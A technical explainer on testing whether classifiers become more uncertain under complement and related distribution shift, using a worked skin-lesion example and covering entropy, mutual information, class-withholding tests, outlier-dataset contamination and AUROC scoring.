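# Testing whether a model's uncertainty rises when the data change: complement-distribution and related-distribution tests

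## What the two tests ask of a model

Developers usually test a machine-learning classifier on examples from the same source as its training data. In use, it also receives other data, such as pictures from another camera, records of patients in another country, or kinds of object missing from the training set. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) lists images from different hospitals and machines, roads in different cities and speech in different accents, and treats such changes as normal. If a classifier attaches a probability to each answer, its confidence should fall when the data stop resembling the training data. How far it should fall depends on what has changed, and two kinds of test check this. A complement test uses classes or regions of input that are absent, or nearly absent, from the training data. A related test keeps the task and the list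 of possible answers but takes the data from another source, such as another hospital, country or year.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers train a classifier on 6,000 photographs of skin lesions from hospital A, 1,000 for each of six types, including melanoma and the common mole. They hold back another 600 photographs, gathered the same way at the same hospital, as in-distribution data. The classifier identifies 90% of these correctly. For the related test, the engineers collect 600 photographs of the same six types from hospital B, which has different cameras, lighting and patients. Accuracy there drops to 80%. For the complement test, they use 100 photographs of a seventh type, vascular lesions, which hospital A also treats but which the engineers kept out of training. Accuracy on these is necessarily zero because "vascular lesion" is not among the classifier's six possible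 answers.

### Measuring how sure a model is

For each photograph the classifier outputs six probabilities that add up to 1. This list is its predictive distribution, and the largest number in it is its confidence. Confidence ignores how the remaining probability is spread. Entropy takes that into account:

H(p) = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability of type k and ln is the natural logarithm. If the classifier gives melanoma 0.90 and each of the other five types 0.02, melanoma contributes 0.90 × 0.105 ≈ 0.095 and each of the others 0.02 × 3.91 ≈ 0.078, so the entropy is about 0.49. With 0.50 for melanoma and 0.10 for each of the others, it is about 1.50. With 0.50 each for melanoma and mole, confidence is still 0.50 but entropy is only 0.69, because the other four types have zero probability. Entropy is highest, at ln 6 ≈ 1.79, when every type gets one sixth.

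High entropy can have different causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, such as a photograph too blurred to tell a melanoma from a mole, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data of the right kind would reduce. Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, draw the same distinction for devices that read imagined movements from brain activity. They say epistemic uncertainty should be high for a class the model never learned. But brain recordings are so noisy, and aleatoric uncertainty therefore so high, that for many of their subjects the model could be more uncertain about the familiar classes than about the unfamiliar one.

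One common way to pull the two apart uses an ensemble, meaning several models that engineers train separately on the same data. They average the members' predictive distributions and take the entropy of that average, which is the total uncertainty. From it they subtract the average entropy of the individual members:

I = H(average of the pₘ) − average of the H(pₘ)

Mutual information is the total entropy, meaning the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction, minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. It measures how much the members disagree and serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. For example, both members of a two-member ensemble might give a blurred photograph a probability of 0.5 for melanoma and 0.5 for mole. Total entropy and each member's entropy are then both 0.69, so mutual information is zero and all the uncertainty is aleatoric. On an odd but sharp photograph,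 one member might give melanoma 0.99 and the other might give mole 0.99. The average is again 0.5 for each class, with entropy 0.69, but each member's entropy is only 0.06, so mutual information is about 0.64.

*Favour* (2023) uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence as its epistemic measure, which equals mutual information when the ensemble members are weighted equally. It classes entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, which is a little misleading for the entropy of an averaged prediction, because that includes both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information also depends on the members disagreeing. If they share a mistake, it stays near zero, however uninformative the training data were. Mulder and colleagues think no good method yet exists for separating the two kinds of uncertainty.

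### Why "a different distribution" is too loose

Researchers call data that differ from the training data out-of-distribution, or OOD. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) applies the term whenever the joint distribution of inputs and answers differs between training and test. *FORTE* (2024) describes OOD data as data that did not come from the distribution behind the training set.

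Taken literally, this definition covers far too much. If moles make up 1,050 of hospital A's next 6,000 cases instead of 1,000, and that reflects a real change in who comes to the clinic, the new cases are OOD, and so is a picture of random noise. A sensible classifier would treat the extra moles almost exactly as before and could not produce a useful answer for the noise, so a claim that it "handles OOD data" could mean nearly anything. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, start from the same inequality of distributions but require assumptions about the type and degree of the shift, because no model can generalise to test data that bear no resemblance to its training data.

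Mulder and colleagues use a stricter criterion, counting a case as OOD only if its probability under the training distribution is about zero. The extra moles are not OOD by this criterion, but the vascular lesions clearly are, since their label had probability zero in training. It is unclear whether hospital B's images are OOD, because its camera may produce pictures that hospital A would almost never have produced. Mulder and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar examples of a known class are harder to define.

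Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, had already objected to treating any other dataset as OOD, and wanted benchmarks in which the data differ in meaning within a stated context. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise the standard definition, which they call difference-in-distribution. They worry that researchers may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. They distinguish four types of distribution: transformed, related, complement and synthetic. They also offer a template for stating which shift a study covers. The working definitions that follow fit those four names to the skin-lesion case and are not Farquhar and Gal's wording.

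Transformed data are in-distribution data after a known operation, such as hospital A's photographs with added blur. *Monitizer* (2024) describes a tool that tests neural-network monitors and generates such data automatically, and it notes that the distortion must be strong enough to turn an in-distribution input into an OOD one. Related data involve the same task and the same set of possible answers but come from a different source, such as hospital B. Complement data belong to classes or input regions that the training distribution leaves out, such as the vascular lesions. Synthetic data come from an artificial process. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset for OOD research, includes 25 kinds of synthetic data with 500 images of each, including random noise, plain black, stripes and pictures with their pixels shuffled.

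*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses "complement" more broadly, to mean all inputs outside the in-distribution set. Many of hospital B's photographs would count in that sense too. The narrower sense is more useful for testing, because a model should respond differently to hospital B's photographs than to a vascular lesion.

### The right behaviour on each test

The classifier should be highly uncertain on the vascular lesions. It has to divide its probability among six labels, none of them correct, so a high probability on any one of them would mislead the doctor. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) describes the same problem for a weather-service chatbot. Users can type anything, and most of it matches no weather request, but the model must still produce a predictive distribution.

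With six labels, the model's confidence in its top label cannot fall below one sixth, but no true frequency determines how far above that it should be. In practice, the test therefore checks whether the vascular lesions get higher uncertainty than the held-out photographs of known types. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that a random vascular lesion gets a higher uncertainty score than a random held-out photograph of a known type. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) sets the stronger requirement that a model make no prediction on new classes. A developer can meet it with a cut-off on uncertainty, provided that uncertainty is higher for new classes than for known ones.

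Some models behave this way, at least on small problems. In the two-class experiments of *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), a Gaussian process (a statistical method that keeps a probability distribution over whole functions) gave out-of-distribution points a probability of about 0.5 with high uncertainty, regardless of the amount of training data. The ordinary ReLU neural networks in the comparison did not become more uncertain on such points.

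*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* objects to the whole approach. A cat-dog classifier may confidently misclassify an airplane, because uncertainty about whether a picture shows a cat or a dog differs from uncertainty about whether it shows either. This is a sound and strong argument against using a classifier's uncertainty as the only detector of strange inputs, but it does not excuse the confident answer. A doctor who reads "melanoma, 0.95" under a picture of a vascular lesion has received a false probability, whatever question the engineers trained the classifier to answer.

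The standard for hospital B is different because its photographs have right answers among the six classes. Uncertainty should rise only as much as errors do. Accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, so average confidence should fall from about 0.90 to about 0.80. If it stays at 0.90, errors are twice as common as the classifier's confidence implies. If it falls to 0.40, it implies 360 errors in 600 photographs when there are only 120, and doctors will spend their time rechecking correct answers. If hospital B's photographs were as easy as hospital A's, confidence should not change. Calibration is this agreement between stated confidence and the share of right answers. Matching the average is only the minimum, because the classifier should also be less confident about the photographs it gets wrong.

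*Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning*, a medical study, treats slides from other centres and slides with unfamiliar lesions as separate problems. To test the first, the researchers trained models only on slides from their own centre. The models scored a perfect AUC (the same measure as AUROC, here for telling two diagnoses apart) on that centre's validation slides but only 0.63 to 0.69 on external ones, where 0.5 is guessing. The researchers then ran each prediction repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off and rejected the cases whose results varied too much. A cut-off that removed at most 10% of internal predictions removed more than 50% of external ones. Uncertainty therefore rose on the external slides, as it should, but it is less clear whether it rose enough, because many external predictions still passed even though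 the models did not do much better than chance on those slides.

Uncertainty can also rise without being useful. *Uncertainty-Aware Single-Channel Surface EMG Classification for Low-Resource Hand Gesture Recognition* describes a classifier that recognises hand gestures from one muscle sensor. On an external dataset of 40 people, its accuracy stayed above chance, but its uncertainty was near the maximum for every person, regardless of how accurately it classified their gestures. Discarding the less certain half of the predictions improved accuracy by only 2.6 percentage points.

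Papers disagree about whether uncertainty on related data should follow errors alone. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) argues that detectors should flag the change of conditions itself, for instance when a vision system trained on daytime scenes is used at night, because its performance may well suffer. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues instead that a monitor should catch wrong predictions, and that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety. Both demands are reasonable, but they apply to different tools. An alarm for changed conditions can be raised once for the whole of hospital B, whereas the probability given with a single diagnosis is about that diagnosis and can only be judged fairly by how often such diagnoses are right.

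### Unknown classes and held-out regions

None of the six labels is correct for a vascular lesion. Other complement tests leave out part of the input range but keep the same labels. For example, the engineers might train the model only on adults and then test it on children who have the same six lesion types. Each child's photograph has a correct label, so the engineers can measure both errors and uncertainty.

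Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, built a test of this sort using Farquhar and Gal's term "complement-distributions". They fitted networks with a distribution over their weights to 370 noisy points from the middle section of a wavy curve, then tested them on 130 points beyond both ends of that section. Some of the networks did not show the expected rise in uncertainty, yet predicted part of the right-hand stretch accurately. Others, fitted with a computationally demanding sampling method, were so overconfident that their 95% intervals hardly ever contained the true values.

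A network can be confident and correct outside its training data, but its uncertainty should still have risen there. Many curves fit the training points in the middle equally well and diverge at the ends, so the data could not determine which curve was right. The network was correct because its built-in assumptions happened to suit this one. This conflict between being correct and being too confident cannot arise with an unknown class, because no confident answer could be correct.

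Sheinkman and Wade also ran a milder version, with test points from a range only slightly broader than the training range, and suggested calling it "related-distributions". The difference between a held-out region and a related source is evidently one of degree.

### Semantic shift and covariate shift

Most papers sort these cases into covariate shift and semantic shift. Under covariate shift, as Tamang and colleagues define it, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes while P(y|x), the probability of each answer given the input, stays the same. Under semantic shift, as *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines it, the test classes do not overlap with the training classes. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) illustrates both with a self-driving car that learned in sunny weather. It should still recognise a car in snow, but it should decline to classify a deer if deer were never among its classes. A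 related test resembles covariate shift, and a complement test resembles semantic shift.

The match is imperfect. The children's photographs belong to a complement test, but their shift is covariate because no new class appears. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) gives blurred and otherwise corrupted copies of the training images as the typical case of covariate shift, but here they count as transformed data.

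Hospital B may break the condition that P(y|x) stays the same. If melanomas and moles are equally likely to produce a given photograph, the right probability of melanoma for that photograph is 10% where one in ten of these lesions is a melanoma, and 30% where three in ten are. The correct degree of doubt about the same photograph therefore differs between the two settings. Tamang and colleagues count any change in P(y|x) as semantic shift, so they would have to class this case with the vascular lesions, although every label is familiar. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, equate a task with P(y|x), and by that standard hospital B would be setting a different task. "Same task" in a related test therefore has to be defined more loosely, as the same question with the same possible answers.

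Both shifts can also occur together. If the vascular lesions came from a third clinic with its own camera, high uncertainty might be mostly due to the camera. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that current detectors rely heavily on covariate shift even when they are meant to find new classes, and that they easily mistake known classes from a changed source for unknown ones. The example takes its seventh type from hospital A to avoid this problem.

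## Building a complement test from kinds of data left out of training

In the skin-lesion example, the engineers made vascular lesions an unknown class by leaving them out of training. They could also leave out a range of inputs, such as an age group, or test on pictures from an unrelated collection. Some of these methods take more work than others, and some are more likely to mislead. A badly built test can give a model a high score for reasons unrelated to the missing class.

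### Withholding a class and retraining

Hospital A has photographs of seven lesion types. The engineers withhold one type by removing all its photographs from the training and validation data, then train a new classifier on the other six. They run this classifier on held-out photographs of all seven types and compute the AUROC for separating the withheld type from the known ones. They then put that type back and repeat the process for each of the other six types, training a new network each time.

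The main advantage is that the camera, lighting and patients stay much the same, so a rise in uncertainty is probably due to the lesion type. Ahmed and Courville recommend withheld classes as the default test for object recognition largely for this reason. They also advise against always using the same unknown classes, because those classes may happen to favour one method.

Which class they withheld mattered a great deal in their experiments. They withheld each class of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, one at a time and flagged the images on which the classifier had low confidence. They measured average precision, roughly the share of flagged images that belong to the withheld class, averaged over many cut-offs. Random flagging would score about 10%. Flagging by low confidence scored 49% when deer were withheld and 14% when automobiles were.

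They built harder versions from ImageNet, a photograph collection that usually has 1,000 classes. One version uses six kinds of spider, so they can withhold the black widow, for example, and train the classifier on the other five. On this version, flagging low-confidence images scored 21% on average, while flagging images at random would score 17%.

Retraining means that the engineers never test the classifier they will use. The hospital will presumably want one trained on all seven types, but each test classifier is trained on only six. The rotation therefore tests the training recipe, and the engineers have to assume that the final classifier behaves like the ones they tested. The rotation also requires one training run per class, which is practical for a small network but not for a very large one.

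Mulder and colleagues used this rotation, which they call leave-one-class-out OOD detection, on brain recordings. Someone using a device that reads four movements will eventually do something else. The outer loop of their algorithm goes through the people, because brain signals differ so much between people that each person needs a separate model. The inner loop goes through the four classes. For each class, they train a new network on the person's recordings of the other three, test it on all four and compute an AUROC.

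They use 75% of the recordings of the three known classes for training, 10% for validation and 15% for testing. They then add an equal number of recordings of the withheld movement to the test set. With 144 recordings per class, this gives 324 recordings for training, about 43 for validation and about 65 for testing, plus about 65 of the withheld movement.

The study compares seven uncertainty measures on three public datasets. Monte Carlo dropout was the most reliable. It runs each recording through the network 50 times with random parts switched off, then takes the entropy of the averaged prediction. The baseline uses the network's ordinary output from a single run. The last two columns give the median AUROC for detecting the withheld class.

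| Dataset | People | Recordings per class | Average AUROC among known classes | Baseline | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNCI2014 | 9 | 144 | 0.837 | 0.547 | 0.597 |
| Schirrmeister2017 | 12 | 120 | 0.958 | 0.545 | 0.737 |
| Stieger2021 | 62 | 450 | 0.912 | 0.665 | 0.679 |

The networks separated familiar movements from one another far better than they separated familiar from unfamiliar ones. When each class was withheld in turn, rest and movements of both hands were easier to detect as unfamiliar in the 62-person dataset than movements of the left or right hand alone. Mulder and colleagues suggest that this is because left-hand and right-hand signals are roughly mirror images, whereas moving both hands produces about twice the activity and rest produces little. In the 12-person dataset, the hand movements got higher scores than other classes under Monte Carlo dropout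 and lower scores under another method, so withholding only one class could have changed how the methods ranked.

### Withholding a region of the input

The engineers can withhold a range of some measured quantity instead of a class. They might leave a gap inside the training range by training on patients under 40 and over 50 and testing on those in between. Or they might leave out a tail by training on patients under 60 and testing on older ones. Sheinkman and Wade ran a tail test when they tested on points beyond both ends of a curve. As with the children's photographs, the engineers can measure errors as well as uncertainty. They can also widen the withheld range step by step and check that uncertainty grows with it.

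Lazebnik (2024), in *Introducing ’Inside’ Out of Distribution*, calls the two cases "inside" and "outside" and defines them separately for each feature. A detector first tests whether a new value is out-of-distribution for that feature. An out-of-distribution value is inside if the training data contain both a smaller and a larger value, and outside otherwise.

The distinction matters because data on both sides of a gap limit what can happen within it. Suppose the risk of a disease is 20% at ages 40 and 50 and never changes by more than 2 percentage points a year. At 45 it must be between 10% and 30%. If the data stop at 50, the risk at 60 could be anywhere from 0% to 40%, and the range keeps widening with age. A good model should therefore become less certain in both regions, and should usually be least certain far out in a tail.

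Lazebnik's experiments are consistent with this, although they measured errors rather than uncertainty. They used artificial datasets with up to 50 features, and each feature's training values came from two ranges separated by a gap. Predictions were worse on average for outside points than for inside ones.

Lazebnik points out that a single outlier can make the definition fail. If 999 training values lie between 0 and 1 and one is a million, a new value of 10 counts as inside, although for practical purposes it is far outside. To fix this, Lazebnik requires two separate parts of the training data, one on each side of the new value, with the new value out-of-distribution for both.

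A gap also has to be empty, or nearly empty, of training data. Lazebnik illustrates an inside case with a model of male height that learns only from Bolivia (average 163.0 cm, standard deviation 5.5) and the Netherlands (183.8 cm, standard deviation 7.1). Most other countries have averages in between. But a man of 173 cm is less than two standard deviations from either average, so the training data would contain plenty of men his height even without those countries. To build a real gap, the engineers would have to remove men of middling height from the training data.

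Checking one feature at a time can miss combinations that are absent from the training data. If hospital A's young patients all have small lesions and its old patients all have large ones, a large lesion on a 25-year-old is within the training range for both age and size, but the classifier was never trained on that combination. Photographs add another problem because they don't record the patient's age directly. The skin of a 45-year-old may look just like that of people aged 39 and 51, in which case there is no gap in the images and no reason for uncertainty to rise. Gap tests are easier to interpret when the withheld quantity is itself an input, such as a blood value.

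### Bringing in a separate dataset

The engineers can also test the finished classifier on a dataset that has no classes in common with the training data. They convert the new images to the same format as the training images and compare the classifier's uncertainty on them with its uncertainty on held-out in-distribution photographs. This requires no retraining, so it works for very large models and for models whose training data the engineers do not have. It also tests the classifier that the hospital will use. But the new images differ from the old ones in many ways besides class, and the engineers have to decide how different they should be.

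Researchers describe outliers as near or far. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* defines near OOD data as data that look like the training data but differ in meaning, and far OOD data as data that differ in both appearance and meaning. For the skin-lesion classifier, an unfamiliar kind of lesion would be near and a photograph of a shoe would be far.

A common far test uses a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and takes its outliers from SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street. The best method that *Raising the Bar* cites, a Vision Transformer (a type of neural network), scored an AUROC above 0.995 on this test. Scores this close to the maximum of 1 leave little room to distinguish a good method from a better one. A high score is also weak evidence of how a method would do on harder cases, since it could separate house numbers from animals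 and vehicles by colour and texture alone.

Whether a dataset is near or far depends on the model, and the paper notes that no model-independent measure of nearness exists. For ensembles trained on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, CIFAR-10 should be the near test and SVHN the far one. In the paper's results, however, SVHN was slightly harder for two of the six ensembles, with an AUROC of 0.811 against 0.826 for CIFAR-10 in one case.

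Far tests are still useful as a minimum requirement. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) introduces 17 sets of very simple artificial images, such as plain black or white ones. A detector fails a set if it accepts more than 10% of the images as familiar. One detector, which measures how far the network's internal representation of an image lies from those of the training classes, did well on natural photographs with some models but accepted every black image with another model. Failing such a test is a serious fault in a system whose camera may break, though passing it proves little.

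### Generating harder outliers

The researchers behind *Raising the Bar* wanted near outliers without having to search for a suitable dataset. They used a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to make pictures that a second network cannot tell from real ones. They added two terms to the quantity that the generator minimises:

L = L(GAN) + λₚ · D − λₛ · I

Here D is the perceptual distance between generated and training images, and I is the mutual information of an ensemble trained on the known classes. The weights λₚ and λₛ set how much each term counts. The generator therefore makes images that look similar to the training images but make the ensemble members disagree. The researchers then discard images with too little mutual information, which may show a known class, and those with too much, which no longer look similar enough to the training images. For CIFAR-10,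 they keep images with mutual information from 0.2 to 0.6.

Scores on the generated pictures were much lower than on the usual outliers. The table gives AUROCs based on entropy.

| Training data and model | Usual outliers | Generated outliers |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), one ResNet-18 | 0.99 (Fashion-MNIST, clothing) | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 ensemble | 0.98 (SVHN), 0.91 (CIFAR-100) | 0.86 |
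| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 ensemble | 0.89 (SVHN), 0.83 (CIFAR-10) | 0.62 |
| ImageNet, large Vision Transformer | 0.91 (ImageNet-O) | 0.85 |

These results are good evidence that the usual tests were too easy, but it is harder to infer from them how a model would treat a real new class. The generated ImageNet pictures contain patches of familiar objects in an odd order and show nothing recognisable, so they are synthetic data by the definitions used here.

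The researchers also argue, too optimistically, that developers may not need a real outlier dataset at all, because models that do better on the generated pictures broadly do better on the usual outlier datasets. Among the six ensembles trained on CIFAR-10, the one built from Inception-v3 networks ranked fifth against SVHN but first on the generated pictures. The differences between most of the ensembles are small, but a developer choosing between them would have reached opposite conclusions about the Inception-v3 ensemble depending on which test they used.

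I expect the choice of distance to depend on the setting, so a skin clinic should start with lesions it might actually receive, and report results for near and far outliers separately.

### Known classes hidden among the outliers

A separate dataset often contains classes it is meant to leave out. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of a dozen outlier sets used with ImageNet and counted those that showed one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The share was 59.5% in Places (scenes), 57.0% in Species (living things), 25.6% in Textures and 20.2% in ImageNet-O. It was below 5% in only two sets.

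Choosing unknown classes carefully by name does not keep known classes out of the images. The Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) uses 1,000 "hard" and 1,000 "easy" unknown classes, chosen by their distance from the known ones in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Bitterwolf and colleagues found known classes in 41.6% of the images in SSB-hard and 53.4% in SSB-easy.

Some of this contamination comes from overlapping classes. Places has a class called "hayfield", for example, and ImageNet has one called "hay". The engineers can find these overlaps by comparing the two lists of classes. In other cases, the picture also shows an object that its label doesn't mention. A photograph labelled "table knife" may include a plate, which is an ImageNet class. The engineers can find these cases only by looking at the pictures.

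The damage is easy to estimate. Suppose a share c of the supposed outliers really shows known classes, and the model is as certain about them as about any other known image. If its AUROC on the true outliers is A, the measured value is:

measured AUROC = (1 − c) · A + c · 0.5

With c = 0.416, as in SSB-hard, a model whose true AUROC is 0.95 appears to score 0.76, and a perfect model would score at most 0.79.

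Contamination can also rank models in the wrong order. A weaker model with a true AUROC of 0.85 might fail to recognise the hidden objects and be as uncertain about those pictures as about real outliers. Its measured score would stay at 0.85, well above that of the better model. Bitterwolf and colleagues give a real example, a picture of a desert road with a pole beside it. A Vision Transformer recognised the pole, which is an ImageNet class, and the evaluation counted its confidence as an error. An older network did not recognise the pole, and the evaluation counted its uncertainty as correct.

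Their replacement, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They checked each candidate class against dictionary definitions and species lists, then inspected every image by hand. Because nobody can keep all 1,000 ImageNet classes in mind, they displayed a classifier's five best guesses beside each image. They removed any image that showed even part of an object from a known class, and any image they were unsure about. The work is slow, but they argue that no automatic filter could replace it, because a filter that could find the hard cases would already solve the problem the dataset is meant to test.

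### Differences that give the answer away

A dataset that shares no classes with the training data may also differ from it in resolution, background or compression, and those differences alone could make a model uncertain about the outliers.

Ahmed and Courville tested for this with a detector too simple to recognise any object. It describes the colour values of individual pixels in CIFAR-10 with a mixture of three bell curves and flags images whose pixels do not fit. On four of five common outlier sets, its average precision was about 97% or more. On the fifth, which consists of patches cut from photographs of scenes, it scored 58%, but measuring the amount of edges in each picture gave about 87.5%. When they withheld classes from CIFAR-10 itself, the pixel detector fell to 11%, close to the 10% expected from random flagging, so the withheld classes offered almost no shortcut of this kind.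 One of the separate sets, Tiny-ImageNet, also shared dogs, cats, frogs and birds with CIFAR-10, so a perfect score on it would not have been desirable.

Withholding a class from the same source does not rule out all shortcuts. If hospital A photographs vascular lesions in a different room, the colour of the wall may be enough to identify them.

### Tuning on the outliers used for testing

Many detection methods have a cut-off or other settings to choose. If the engineers choose these settings using the same vascular lesions that they later use for the test, the result shows how well the method finds vascular lesions after it has been tuned to find them.

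Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a procedure called OD-test, which uses three datasets:

1. Train the model on the source dataset.
2. Choose the cut-off and other settings so that they best separate the source's validation data from one set of outliers.
3. Fix these settings and measure how accurately the method separates the source's test data from a different set of outliers.
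4. Repeat for every suitable combination of datasets and average the results.

They ran 308 combinations for each method. The clearest result came from an ordinary classifier trained to tell the source data from one set of outliers. It was almost perfect on those two datasets but averaged 68% on a third, where guessing would get 50%. In general, a two-dataset test most overstated the performance of the methods with the most freedom to adapt to the tuning outliers.

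The engineers can apply the same idea to withheld classes. With seven lesion types, they would train on five, tune on one and test on the remaining one. There are 21 ways to choose the two withheld types, and either type can serve for tuning, so 21 classifiers give 42 results.

By this standard, the brain-recording study has a weakness. Two of its methods need tuning, and Mulder and colleagues tuned them on the first person in each dataset, separately for each withheld class. They left that person out of the results, but they tested everyone else on the same withheld class they had used for tuning. One of the methods measures the distance to the k-th nearest training example, and in one dataset they chose k = 1 when left-hand movements were the unknown class and k = 106 when tongue movements were. They could not have chosen k this way for a movement they had not anticipated. Neither method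 beat Monte Carlo dropout, which did not need this tuning, so the main conclusion still holds.

### Pretraining that already covered the class

Many classifiers start from a network that was pretrained on a much larger dataset. Engineers may remove vascular lesions from their own training data and still end up with a model that was trained on thousands of them. The Vision Transformers with the highest scores on the CIFAR tests were pretrained in this way, and the pretraining images very probably included cats and trucks.

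It is less clear how much this distorts the results. Bitterwolf and colleagues examined models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 classes, and found no sign that the pretraining helped particularly with the outlier classes it covered. For example, a classifier trained on ImageNet-21K correctly labelled 92% of their Galápagos fur seal pictures as fur seals. But a detector built on a network with the same kind of pretraining, and then trained on the usual 1,000 classes, accepted 98% of those pictures as familiar, often mistaking the animals for sea lions.

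That result covers only one pretraining collection and one kind of task, so other cases may differ. If the engineers know what the pretraining covered, they can compare withheld classes that it included with withheld classes that it did not, or train a second model from scratch. If they do not know, as is usual with large language models, they can say only that the class was absent from their own training data.

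### Checks to run before scoring a model

Most of these faults are detectable before anyone computes an uncertainty score for the model under test.

- Compare the class lists and write down what counts as a known class, then look at the pictures. A set of 100 is small enough to inspect completely. For a large set, a random sample of 400 with no known classes in it means that the true share is probably below 0.75%, since the upper 95% limit after n clean cases is about 3/n.
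- Look for patients and near-identical photographs that appear in both the training and the test data. A patient with a mole and a vascular lesion side by side may have put the withheld type into the training set under the label "mole".
- Try to separate the outliers from the in-distribution photographs by file size, resolution, average colour and amount of edges. A high score is a warning, though it need not be a fault, because vascular lesions really are redder than most moles. Repeating the check on the skin around the lesion, with the lesion itself cropped out, shows whether the background gives the answer away.
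- For a gap or tail test, count the training cases inside the withheld region and look for stray values beyond it.
- Train a separate classifier on all the types, including the withheld one. If even this classifier cannot tell vascular lesions from moles, the photographs may not contain the difference, and a low score on the complement test would be no fault of the model.
- Record the pretraining data, and decide which outliers are for tuning and which are for testing. Keep the test outliers out of reach until every setting is final.

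## Scoring a complement test, and why uncertainty can stay low

Once the photographs have passed these checks, the engineers run the six-class classifier on the vascular lesions and on held-out photographs of the known types. They record an uncertainty score, such as entropy, for each photograph and count how often the vascular lesions score higher than the known types. The score often separates the two groups poorly, sometimes because of how it is defined and sometimes because of what the classifier learned or how it extrapolates.

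### AUROC by hand

Suppose four known lesions have entropies of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four vascular lesions have entropies of 0.25, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Taking one lesion from each group gives 16 pairs. The vascular lesion at 0.25 is above two of the known ones, the one at 0.5 is above three, and the other two are above all four. The vascular lesion therefore has the higher entropy in 2 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 13 pairs, and the AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81. A tie would count as half a pair.

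Dividing all eight values by ten keeps every pair in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.81. But the highest entropy among the vascular lesions is now 0.09, so for each one the classifier gives at least 98% to one of its six labels. A doctor would receive four wrong diagnoses, all nearly certain. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the values, the engineers should also report the average confidence in each group, or the share of vascular lesions that get a confidence above 0.9.

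AUROC is also only an estimate. With 100 vascular lesions and 600 known ones, an AUROC of 0.81 has a margin of error of about ±0.05 by a standard approximation, so a difference of 0.02 between two classifiers may be due to chance.

### False alarms and rare outliers

AUROC covers every possible cut-off, but the hospital will use only one. Suppose it sends every photograph with an entropy of 0.5 or more to a specialist. In the small example, this catches three of the four vascular lesions (a 75% detection rate) and also sends one of the four known lesions (a 25% false-alarm rate). To catch the last vascular lesion, the hospital would have to lower the cut-off to 0.25, which would double the false-alarm rate to 50%. Reporting the false-alarm rate at a fixed detection rate, such as 95%, shows this trade-off.

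In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Yucen Lily Li and colleagues chose cut-offs that accepted 95% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, then measured the share of outliers that were also accepted. They call this share FPR@95, short for false-positive rate. A false positive here is a missed outlier, not a false alarm about a familiar picture. Across 14 image classifiers and three outlier sets, a cut-off on confidence missed 66.5% of the outliers on average.

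The usefulness of an alarm also depends on how common outliers are. Precision is the share of alarms that are right:

precision = d · π / (d · π + f · (1 − π))

Here d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and π is the share of outliers among all cases. Suppose a cut-off detects 80% of vascular lesions and raises false alarms on 10% of lesions of known types. If half of all photographs show vascular lesions, precision is 89%. If only 1% do, 1,000 photographs produce 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones, and precision falls to about 7%. At the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8% for half the alarms to be correct.

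The AUROC is the same in both settings because it always compares one outlier with one known case. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) benchmark 23 methods using their Python package for handling uncertainty. They trim the larger group in each test so that half the cases are outliers. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but a hospital that wants to know how many alarms will be false has to use its own share of outliers in the formula.

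### Entropy, mutual information and other scores

Either confidence or entropy can serve as the uncertainty score for a single network, and neither is always better. Li and colleagues report that, for an ordinary ResNet-50 image classifier, confidence missed 66% of a set of texture pictures and entropy missed 52%. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of objects from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, confidence missed 77% and entropy missed 82%.

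An ensemble's uncertainty can also be scored by mutual information, which should suit a complement test because it stays low for a known lesion that is merely ambiguous. In the earlier two-member example, the blurred photograph and the odd but sharp one had the same entropy, but mutual information was zero for the first and 0.64 for the second. So only mutual information would rank a vascular lesion that the members disagree on above a blurred mole.

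Entropy can also detect an unfamiliar image that mutual information misses. If every member gives a vascular lesion 0.6 for melanoma and 0.4 for mole, entropy is 0.67 and mutual information is zero, so only entropy ranks the lesion as more uncertain than a clear photograph of a mole. The better score therefore depends on how many known cases are ambiguous and how readily the members disagree about unfamiliar ones.

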